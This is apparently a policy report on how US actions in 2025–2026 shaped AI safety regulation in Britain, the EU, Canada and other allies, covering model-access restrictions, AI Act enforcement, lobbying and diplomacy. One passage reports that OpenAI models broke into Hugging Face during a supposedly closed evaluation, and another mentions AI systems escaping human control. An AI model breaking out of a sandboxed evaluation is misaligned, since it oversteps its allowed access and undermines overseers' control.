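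British hospitals, banks and government researchers who used Fable 5 lost access to it without warning. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, spent a weekend lobbying for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The Commerce Department lifted the export restrictions on June 30 after a security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

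The legal basis for the order was doubtful, since customers abroad use these models over the internet and nobody ships the model itself. But the administration has often restricted access without issuing orders. In late June it asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By July both labs needed government approval to add partners for their restricted models, according to a CNBC report cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official said that companies took part voluntarily, but what had happened to Anthropic in June gave labs good reason to agree.

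In September this system began to affect the British institute. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to the institute first. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American officials had examined them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official who called this the policy for "every new frontier model". Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. That doesn't necessarily contradict the official, since American reviewers may have seen Astra first.

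The administration reversed itself within three weeks. On October 12, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute would keep its early access, for which he had lobbied. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

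American officials said these restrictions were needed to secure American computer systems first. There is no sign that they asked Britain to change a law in return for access, so this was not issue linkage. In September, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, offered another explanation, arguing that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a foreign institute's early access can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. If McBride is right, Britain could lose its access again without doing anything to provoke it.

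### The effect on British law

British ministers could conclude from the events of June and September that a testing institute needs legal powers, because labs can otherwise ignore it. But they could also draw the opposite lesson, that Britain should avoid antagonizing the US government and companies that can cut off its access to AI.

In October, within about a week of the American reversal, British ministers added a clause on AI to a cybersecurity bill. According to Smith, it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and penalize those that refuse. A lab could fall under the clause if, for example, a British energy company relied on its model. The timing suggests that the September dispute contributed to the decision, but a run of cyberattacks involving AI gave ministers another reason.

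In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for Britain to do more on AI safety. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models and of mandatory incident reporting. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release.

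On December 5 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, said that independent evaluation of AI models before release should be required, as it is for aircraft and medicines. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a testing law the next day. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he argued Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone, including the AI it needs to defend itself against AI.

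This is much better evidence than anything in the record on tariffs, troops or chips. Reynolds, a minister in an allied government, publicly gave dependence on foreign AI as a reason for not adopting an AI safety rule. The British government had lost access to American models in June and again in September, so the fear was based on recent experience. Reynolds was also resisting advice from the head of MI6, whose agency works more closely with the Americans than almost any other part of the British state.

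It still does not show that US policy stopped a British law. Reynolds also argued that one country's law can do little when the United States and China develop nearly all the leading models. The government hopes to negotiate common safeguards during its 2027 G20 presidency, and it might have waited for those talks anyway. A minister who dislikes regulation may also cite the risk of losing access as a convenient justification.

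Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, responded to the Mythos 5.1 episode by calling for mandatory testing, arguing that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth". A testing law would probably work against a reluctant lab, which would have to accept testing or lose its British customers. It would work much less well if the White House were opposed, because a lab forbidden to share a model with British testers could obey both governments only by keeping the model out of Britain. Reynolds's fear is therefore more reasonable when Washington is restricting access.

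### The EU's legal powers

The EU has spent less time than Britain testing restricted models but has far more legal authority over them. In spring 2026, when Anthropic had not given the EU access to Mythos Preview, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Those powers took effect on August 2.

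*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for Yicai (高, 2026), explains that the AI Office can do more than request documents and impose fines. If a developer's answers don't show whether it complies, or if the office suspects a systemic risk, the office can demand access to the model itself, which may include source code. It can also order the developer to take the model off the European market.

The table compares these powers with those of other bodies that have tested restricted models or asked for early access to them.

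| Body | Basis for access | What it can do if a lab refuses |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Agreement with each lab | Nothing under current law |
| EU AI Office | The AI Act, for models on the EU market | Fine the lab; restrict or withdraw the model |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Agreement with Anthropic, for Mythos 5 | Nothing itself |
| US government | Voluntary preview of up to 30 days | Has no power to block a launch, but has restricted foreign access |

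The phrase "on the EU market" limits the reach of the EU AI Act. A lab that offers a model only to American organizations has not placed it on that market. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the international law firm CMS, found it unclear whether the Act would cover a model that was blocked in the EU but used to hack European systems. The AI Office may therefore have the least right to see the most dangerous models, which labs release only to a few partners. A US restriction on foreign access would widen this gap by keeping more models off the European market.

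If the US ordered a lab not to share a model already on sale in Europe, the lab could face a fine under the AI Act for refusing an evaluation, or penalties under American law for allowing one. The lab would probably obey the US government, which has more power over it, and ask the Commission for patience. The Commission would then have to decide whether to fine a company for following American law, and a fine could start another trade dispute.

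This has not happened yet. ENISA obtained access to Mythos 5 through months of negotiation and began testing it in September, but it did not get Mythos 5.1. The lifting of US export limits on Mythos 5 at the end of June explains this access at least as well as the AI Office's new powers, which took effect a month before testing began.

Competition between the labs has also helped the EU. While Anthropic was still withholding Mythos Preview, OpenAI offered the EU its latest model, GPT-5.5, as TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* reported. A lab loses bargaining power when a rival will supply something similar, unless the US government restrains both.

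### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their additional duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, had found the office very cooperative before August and took the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to have their documents ready.

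The Commission also opened channels for public complaints, for whistleblowers, and for businesses that build products on another company's model and haven't received the information they need. It does not seem to have fined a developer under these rules or ordered one to withdraw a model. The absence of fines and orders is weak evidence of American pressure, because four months is short for a European investigation. The Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and took two years to fine the company.

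Staffing may limit the office more than diplomacy does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They must assess models from several of the world's richest companies, which now release new versions every few weeks.

The office's first test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was supposed to be a closed evaluation. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post and urged the office to use its powers more actively. Developers of models with systemic risk already had to report serious incidents, but until August the office could not penalize them for failing to do so. Its response to the next such incident will better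 show whether it is willing to confront an American lab.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The voluntary Code of Practice shows how American labs responded to European AI safety rules when they had a choice. The European Commission published it on July 10, 2025, in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Those that sign it promise to write down how they will identify and limit severe risks, to evaluate their models, and to report serious incidents.

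The US government had written to the Commission that spring to object to the Code, but most of the large American developers signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Google signed but warned that departures from EU copyright law, slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back European AI.

Meta refused to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said the rest of the Code was harmful to innovation and called the copyright rules overreach.

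xAI's choice is revealing because Musk had been one of the loudest American critics of European tech regulation. If safety duties were what American companies most objected to, one would expect xAI to have rejected that chapter first. It accepted the part of the Code closest to what AI safety researchers ask for, and its quarrel was with the parts about copyright and disclosure.

Signing also served the labs' own interests. The AI Act applies whether or not a company signs the Code, so Meta, which did not sign, still has to show that it complies. The Commission warned that non-signatories could expect more requests for information. The safety chapter also resembles policies that several labs had already published voluntarily. Some US state laws now require similar disclosures, so a lab that left Europe would still have to do part of the work.

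### Lobbying in Brussels and Washington

Companies that sign a code may still have tried to weaken the law behind it. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, estimated in October 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, a third more than in 2023. They added up the budgets that 733 companies and trade associations had declared in the EU's lobbying register. Meta declared the most, at €10 million.

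These figures are a rough guide at best. The companies estimate their own budgets, and the total also includes European and Asian companies. It covers lobbying on every digital law, so nobody can tell how much of it concerned AI, and it omits lobbying of national governments.

In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, according to papers that Time magazine obtained in 2023. Earlier drafts of the AI Act might have treated all general-purpose models as high-risk, but the version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not. OpenAI got much of what it wanted on that point, though the final Act gave the most capable models separate duties on systemic risk.

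European labs lobbied for similar things. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for such models with codes of conduct, after lobbying by the French lab Mistral and the German lab Aleph Alpha. Neither lab needed encouragement from the US government, nor did OpenAI when it lobbied in 2022. Such lobbying lets companies influence the AI Act, but it carries a change in US policy to Europe only if that change makes the lobbying more effective.

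Trump's return to office probably made it easier for American technology companies to enlist the US government against foreign regulation. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would work with Trump to push back against governments that were going after American companies. The presidential memorandum of February 2025 set up a way for companies to report foreign rules that hurt them. In March OpenAI and Google both sent the White House proposals for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI wanted help preventing other countries from imposing their copyright rules on American labs, and Google wanted the government to fight restrictive foreign AI rules. The government has since taken up many of the industry's complaints, most clearly in its trade disputes over fines and digital taxes. But Trump's officials already disliked European regulation, so it is hard to say how much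 the companies persuaded them.

On access to models, the companies followed the government's lead. In June 2026 Anthropic had a commercial interest in continuing to sell Fable 5 abroad, and it argued that the standard applied to it would essentially halt new releases across the industry, but it complied with the government's order. It had signed the Code of Practice in 2025 over the administration's objections, so it was evidently willing to displease officials in its dealings with an ally when they had not given it an order.

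## Speeches, lobbying by diplomats and visa bans

American officials also try to persuade allied governments directly. Their best-known attempt is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, three weeks after Trump's inauguration. The summit was the third in a series of international meetings that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023.

### The Paris speech

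Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the title of a conference a couple of years earlier. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, but that safety concerns did not all "go out the window." When a dominant company asked for safety rules, he wanted governments to check whether the rules would help the public or the company. He was still making that argument in September 2026, when he called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse," according to Sunil's *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026). But he also wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address risks while keeping the country ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026).

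He asked Europe to approach AI with optimism and to adopt rules that would help the technology grow. He complained about the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, but did not name the AI Act. He said the GDPR's costs had led some small firms to block European users. He also invited other countries to follow the American action plan, which was not yet written, if it made sense for them. In the terms of Simmons and colleagues, this was an appeal for emulation, since the plan had no results to learn from.

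Vance said the administration was troubled by reports that foreign governments might be "tightening the screws" on American tech companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that," but he threatened no specific penalty. He was just as general about what he offered, saying that America wanted to be everyone's partner in AI. He gave more detail about the alternative, warning that authoritarian regimes would use AI to strengthen their "military, intelligence, and surveillance capabilities." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes this warning as an example of treating AI as a security contest.

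### The declaration

The summit produced a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) counts 64 signatories. They included Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and every large EU country, as well as China. The declaration set out principles such as openness, transparency and safety but put no duties on developers, so a government could refuse to sign without giving up any AI safety rule.

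A British government spokesperson said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Asked whether Britain was following the United States, the prime minister's spokesperson said he was not aware of the American position. A Labour MP gave the Guardian a different explanation, saying that Britain had little room to be anything but "downstream of the US" and that American AI companies might stop working with Britain's AI Safety Institute if the government seemed too restrictive.

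The official reason is believable, since Britain had organized the first summit around severe risks and signed separate statements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. The government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute a few days later, which fits either explanation. But the MP anticipated, by more than a year, the fear of losing access to American models that ministers would express openly in 2026.

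Emmanuel Macron, the summit's host, defended regulation, saying that AI needed rules in order to move forward. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that people had to trust AI and that the AI Act served this purpose by providing one set of rules instead of 27. She also promised to cut red tape. Macron had already called for simpler European rules, in line with the rest of the world, the evening before Vance spoke, so her promise was not necessarily a concession to Vance. Vance himself said he had noticed a "deregulatory flavor" in conversations at the conference. The Commission announced within a day of the speech that it was withdrawing a draft AI liability law, so it must have been preparing the withdrawal before then.

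### How a speech could change a law

A speech may work as a signal of penalties to come. How much it tells foreign officials depends on whether a government that was bluffing would have given it too. Suppose European officials see a 30% chance that an American administration is determined to punish Europe over its tech rules. A determined administration would certainly give a speech like Vance's, but a bluffing one might give it 80% of the time, because it pleases voters at home and costs nothing. After hearing the speech, officials should raise their estimate to

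0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.35.

Suppose, for illustration, that an allied government sees a 30% chance that the administration means its threats. If the administration then does something that it would certainly do if it were serious, but that a bluffer would do only 20% of the time, the estimate rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 68%. Ten days after Vance's speech, Trump signed the memorandum telling officials to prepare tariffs against foreign digital taxes and rules. The memorandum was a much stronger signal than the speech, and it came so soon afterwards that nobody can isolate the speech's own effect. If fear of penalties did influence allied governments, their concessions should concern the laws that Vance attacked.

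A speech can also help people inside the allied country who already want looser rules. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this "reverberation" in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). In his main example, West Germany agreed in 1978 to stimulate its economy after American pressure, but Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favored the policy and let himself be pushed. Leonard Schoppa found a similar pattern in the American trade talks with Japan of 1989 and 1990. Japan made concessions on public works spending and on a law that restricted large stores, where many Japanese wanted change. It conceded very little on the close ties between companies in the same business group, which few Japanese wanted to change.

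The GDPR fits this account. In May 2025 the Commission proposed freeing more small and medium-sized companies from some of the law's record-keeping, which partly answers Vance's complaint about small firms. But Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had made much the same complaint in his September 2024 report on European competitiveness. American pressure may have helped Draghi's side, which could be tested by checking whether wavering politicians cited that pressure or changed their votes after it. If the account is right, an ally with no such domestic lobby would have ignored Vance's speech.

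Finally, a speech can change what governments discuss. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) argues that the Paris summit cemented a global shift from safety toward action and faster innovation, and treats Vance as the clearest example. Vance seems to have joined a shift that was already under way. France had chosen the name "AI Action Summit" in 2024, while Biden was president. The declaration from the May 2024 Seoul summit had already put innovation and inclusivity beside safety, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), although the summit also obtained voluntary safety commitments from the leading labs. Comparing drafts of the Paris declaration from before and after Trump's inauguration would show whether his officials had removed anything.

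### The letter against the Code of Practice

In April 2025, the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, and it also contacted several European governments. Bloomberg reported that the US did not want the Code adopted in its existing form. Although the Code was only a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, the letter is the clearest known US request that an ally weaken an AI safety measure.

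The Commission published the Code on July 10, more than two months after its target date of May 2. It attributed the delay to requests for a longer consultation. The delay did little to help American companies, because the duties the Code covers still took effect in August.

It is harder to tell whether the letter changed the contents. The March draft had 16 commitments on safety and security and the final version had 10, but the drafters had merged some of them, and the labs were also asking for a shorter text. The drafters had also loosened some requirements before the letter. By March they had made it optional to assess certain risks, such as large-scale discrimination, a change that annoyed several members of the European Parliament. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concludes that American advocacy of deregulation has influenced the EU's priorities in applying the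 AI Act. There is little evidence of that in the Code, since the safety chapter kept its core duties.

### Instructions to diplomats

On August 4, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable instructing American diplomats in Europe to lobby against the Digital Services Act. According to Reuters, which obtained the cable, he told them to seek support among governments and regulators for repealing or amending the act. The suggested amendments included a narrower definition of illegal content, lower fines or none, and an end to the special role of "trusted flaggers," approved organizations that report illegal content and whose reports platforms must handle first. The EU adopted none of these changes in the following months, and in December the Commission fined X €120 million under the act.

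A second cable, dated July 16, 2026, dealt with the aftermath of the June order that had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. Rubio told diplomats worldwide to oppose "digital sovereignty" measures, according to Reuters' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of US tech* (2026). In the cable, the term covered limits on American companies' market access, requirements to keep data or operations in the country, network usage fees, and local rules on matters such as content moderation. He also told diplomats to describe attempts to build rival AI systems from scratch as a waste of time and resources. According to a later version of the story, The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*, the State Department responded to a request for comment by pointing to an editorial in which Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs, called such efforts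 "backward and counterproductive."

That list of objectionable measures does not include testing rules for AI models, and the cable defended testing. It answered European accusations that Washington held a "kill switch" by saying that "requiring a 30-day testing window" before the release of a powerful technology was not one. An American diplomat who used that argument in July would have trouble condemning Britain's or the EU's own pre-release tests in August.

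Rubio told diplomats in a memo of November 23, 2026, to challenge foreign objections to the CLOUD Act, the law on American access to data stored abroad, and to raise the matter by December 19. France and the EU are considering protections against foreign demands for data, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026). The dispute also concerns control over data, and no AI safety rule depends on it.

We know about these instructions because someone leaked them. The record may therefore overrepresent failed lobbying, since an official who loses an argument with the Americans has a reason to tell a reporter, while one who quietly changes a draft has a reason to keep it private.

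### The visa bans

On December 23, 2025, less than three weeks after the fine on X, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of "extraterritorial censorship." The best known was Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had written to Elon Musk about illegal content. The others were campaigners: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, who run the German group HateAid. HateAid was a trusted flagger in Germany, so the department was punishing people for work that, through the August cable, it had asked European governments to curtail.

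None of the five could have repealed the law. Breton had left the Commission in September 2024. The bans make more sense as a warning to current officials, who may hope for an American academic post or board seat after leaving office. Breton had also helped negotiate the AI Act, but the department's complaint against him was about platforms.

Macron called the bans intimidation aimed at European digital sovereignty, and the Commission said it would defend its regulatory autonomy. Britain, which had two citizens on the list, responded more mildly, saying that every country could set its own visa rules and that it supported those working to keep the worst content off the internet. The bans did not stop the Commission from using the Digital Services Act against an American company's AI system. A month later, it opened an investigation into X's chatbot, Grok, which had been producing sexual images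 of real people.

The bans had more effect on the campaigners. Ahmed, who lives in the United States, sued to prevent his detention and deportation. In September 2026 a federal judge in New York, Loretta Preska, dismissed the case, saying that Ahmed "very well may have valid causes of action" but that a recent appeals court ruling left her without jurisdiction (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). An earlier restraining order still protected him. The center's account of his response, *We will not be silenced* (Sarah K, 2026), was defiant. In a separate case, a judge in Washington temporarily blocked a State Department policy against "censorship." The judge found that a coalition of researchers would probably show that the policy unlawfully targeted people for their views (Law360, *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship'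 Policy*).

Visa bans may discourage campaigners who need to travel to the United States from criticizing American companies. Regulators rely on outside researchers for much of their evidence, so extending the bans to people who test AI models could weaken AI safety rules even if the text of the rules stayed the same. The United States has not yet extended them in this way.

### Summits and votes after Paris

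The American position at international meetings has changed less than one might infer from which statements the United States has signed. In June 2025, at the G7 summit in Canada, it joined its allies in a statement on AI and prosperity, which was mostly about adoption by businesses and governments. Two years earlier, under Japan's leadership, the G7 had agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI.

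In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the effects of AI. Many US allies voted in favor, and only Paraguay joined the United States in opposition. That month Britain and the EU also backed the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, but the United States withheld its support.

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi later in February, Kratsios said that the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The United States nevertheless signed the summit's declaration, as did Britain and China. The declaration called for secure and trustworthy AI but relied on voluntary initiatives, so it committed nobody to regulate. India had its own reasons for a summit about growth and access to technology, so the United States may not be the reason the text was weak. In November, Trump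 again rejected global AI regulation, while China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

The administration is more interested in agreements about supply. It leads Pax Silica, an alliance meant to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips. In November 2026 it proposed turning the alliance into a broader pact on economic security. EU countries objected to vague definitions, the wording on superintelligence, and the risk to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The last objection is understandable, because a government that has signed a loosely worded promise to cooperate on AI may later hear that its testing law breaks that promise.

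### Whether open pressure backfires

Putnam thought that foreign pressure was more likely to provoke resistance if the public saw its source as an adversary. Some experimental evidence supports the general idea of a backlash. *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries* (2018), by Guy Grossman, Devorah Manekin and Yotam Margalit, found that the EU's 2015 decision to label goods from Israeli settlements increased Israeli support for hardline policies. Conditions in allied countries now make a backlash more likely. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of people with a favorable view of the United States fell by 20 percentage points or more in Canada, Poland and Sweden, according to the Pew Research Center.

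European politicians have spoken out against American pressure. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, described the American offer to trade lower steel tariffs for softer digital rules as blackmail. After the June 2026 cutoff, Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament's largest group, told Reuters that Europe could not keep building on technology that a foreign government could switch off overnight. *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European AI sovereignty was the main preoccupation as the G7 met in Evian that month. *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the two governments made their call at the Paris technology fair the same week. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Reuters that the administration's habit of using tariffs and sanctions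 on friends as well as enemies made its diplomats' pitch hard to sell.

Angry statements are weak evidence, however, because they are easy to make and a government may use them to cover a concession. Mark Carney won Canada's election of April 2025 largely by promising to stand up to Trump, but his government dropped its digital tax two months later. Votes are better evidence, though their timing can be misleading. In January 2026 the European Parliament backed a report on technological sovereignty by a large majority. The vote came a month after the visa bans and during the Greenland dispute, but members had been working on the report since the previous year.

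The backlash has also mostly concerned who supplies the technology, and a government that wants its own AI industry to catch up may prefer to spare it from strict rules. France has long called for independence from American technology while asking the EU to regulate AI more lightly. An ally that resents Washington could therefore do roughly what Vance had asked and loosen its AI safety rules to help its own companies.

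## Competition and imitation without a US demand

A change in US policy can alter an ally's AI rules even if no US official asks for anything. The ally's government may loosen its rules because it fears losing companies to the United States (competition), or because it copies the leading country's view of AI as a race to be won (emulation).

When the US has made no demand, the best evidence of its influence comes from comparing what allies planned before Trump took office with what they did afterwards, and from the reasons they gave. Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea suit this comparison because all five depend on American protection, the EU's AI Act does not bind them, and each had a proposal for AI rules by the end of 2024.

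### Why looser American rules make strict ones costlier

Geist (2025), a Canadian law professor, wrote that Canada's new AI minister faced a dilemma in May 2025. Canada risked losing companies and capital to the United States if it followed the European model, but it might have no effective answer to the harm that AI does if it followed the American one.

A hypothetical example shows how US regulatory choices can affect Canada's. Suppose a company spends €8 million a year complying with Canadian rules and would spend €6 million in the United States, while moving would cost the equivalent of €5 million a year. The company stays, because moving would save only €2 million a year in compliance costs. If the US government then cuts the American compliance cost to €1 million, moving would save €7 million and the company leaves. Canada loses an employer because of its rules, even though it hasn't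 changed them.

This reasoning fits corporate taxes better than AI safety rules. A company can lower its tax bill by moving, but most AI safety rules apply where a company sells, wherever it is based. A French lab that moved to California would still have to comply with the AI Act to sell its models in Paris. A lab can, however, release a model late in a strict country or not release it there at all, which is easier to do in Australia, with 28 million people, than in the EU, with 450 million.

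Governments also competed for data centers in 2025, and this competition has even less to do with safety rules. Data center operators care mostly about electricity, land and planning permission. A government that drops a testing requirement to attract them probably gets nothing in return, although investors may take the decision as a sign that the country is friendly to business.

### The Brussels effect

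Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, predicted the opposite for regulation in general. In a 2012 article and a 2020 book, she argued that the strictest large market often sets the rules for everyone, because multinational companies find it cheaper to follow one strict standard than to make different products for different countries. She called this the Brussels effect because the EU is usually the strictest market.

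Bradford gave five conditions for the Brussels Effect. The market has to be large, and its government must have both the expertise to regulate and the will to set strict rules. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Companies must also find it impractical to keep a separate version of the product for that market.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted these conditions to AI. They distinguished a *de facto* effect, in which companies change the products they sell outside the EU, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws. They considered both likely for parts of the EU's AI regulation, and expected the EU to have more influence than the US or China. They wrote three months before ChatGPT's release, about a draft of the AI Act that contained little on general-purpose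 models.

An AI company will follow an EU rule worldwide if keeping a separate version for Europe would cost more than following the rule everywhere else as well. Telling only European users that they are talking to a machine costs very little, so a rule requiring that notice may stay in Europe. Training a second model for Europe would be very expensive, so a rule that affects training is more likely to spread. A rule that requires testing a model for dangerous abilities is even more likely to spread. The lab runs the tests once and the results hold in every country, so following the rule elsewhere costs almost nothing extra.

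The labs can avoid this choice by releasing a product in Europe later than elsewhere, as Apple and Meta did. Delaying a release is an easy way to keep versions separate, and Bradford's conditions don't fully account for it. But no lab has yet skipped Europe to avoid a safety test.

If the *de facto* effect holds for safety testing, allies have less reason to fear competition. A British law that required the same tests as the EU would add little to a lab's costs. It would also do less for British safety, because people in Britain would already be using models that the lab had tested for the EU. The British government could reasonably rely on the EU's rules instead, though labs would then send their documents to the EU's AI Office and not to British regulators.

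The *de jure* effect looked strong until about the end of 2024. In April 2021 the EU published its draft AI Act, which placed special duties on "high-risk" systems. Canada introduced a bill covering "high-impact" systems in 2022, Australia proposed rules for "high-risk settings" in 2024, and South Korea passed a law on "high-impact" AI in December 2024. Similar wording doesn't prove that these governments copied the EU, but their approach was at least closer to the EU's than to that of the US, where Congress had passed nothing comparable.

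| Country | Proposal by the end of 2024 | Main change | Date of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Binding rules for developers of the most powerful models | Ministers postponed the bill | February 2025 |
| Canada | Bill on high-impact AI | The bill lapsed, and the next government chose not to revive it | January and June 2025 |
| Australia | Ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI | The government dropped them | December 2025 |
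| Japan | Ruling-party plan for binding duties on the largest developers | An expert panel preferred a law without penalties | December 2024 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, already passed | The government deferred fines and most investigations | September 2025 to January 2026 |

### Britain

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models." In the King's Speech that July, it promised instead to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation." *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) quotes both and calls the second somewhat more tentative. The commitment had begun to soften six months before Trump took office. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, was still saying he would legislate within the next year.

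On February 24, 2025, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the UK's AI safety bill until at least the summer because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. It also described a fear that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* notes that the Guardian's Labour sources were anonymous, and that the chair of a parliamentary committee asked whether the bill's absence had to do with criticism from Vance and Musk.

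Fear of losing companies is a competitive motive, and would be just as strong if Trump had no opinion about British law. Aligning with the administration, in the same month that Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration, sounds more like an attempt to avoid displeasing it. Either way, the report is the most direct evidence from any of the five countries that the change in Washington delayed an AI safety law.

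This explanation fits the first few months of the delay better than the rest. In June 2025, after a long fight in the House of Lords over whether AI companies could train on creative works without permission, Kyle decided to replace the short bill on powerful models with a broader one that would also cover copyright. That meant waiting for the next session of Parliament. When the session opened on May 13, 2026, the King's Speech contained no AI bill. By Jones's account, the government had plans for bills touching on cybersecurity, health data, digital IDs and facial recognition, so a lack of interest in technology can't be the reason. However, Keir Starmer was fighting to stay prime minister at the time.

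His successor, Andy Burnham, has talked much more about the dangers of AI but has not revived the bill. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill," according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Narayan argued that British copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. A lawyer Breese consulted thought this an overstatement, since a developer who trains on unlicensed works risks a lawsuit from their owners but is not banned from developing the model. Narayan's argument also does not apply to the models that people in Britain use, nearly all of which come from abroad.

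Some AI safety rules may arrive by another route, the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. On October 12, Narayan said in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that the government was considering how the bill could deal with AI systems that escape human control, including how companies might report near misses. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in the accompanying press release, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A week later the government tabled the amendment that would give it powers over AI companies abroad. Ministers still have to consult industry and write the detailed rules in secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, so it is not yet known how much the amendment will require of AI labs.

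On November 30 Burnham called for an international agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, which he wants to name the Manchester Compact. It would commit countries to keeping AI under human control and to making developers disclose risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Two days later Business Quarter reported that the agreement would come before any dedicated British law (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Burnham has kept open the option of acting sooner, but on December 6 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026).

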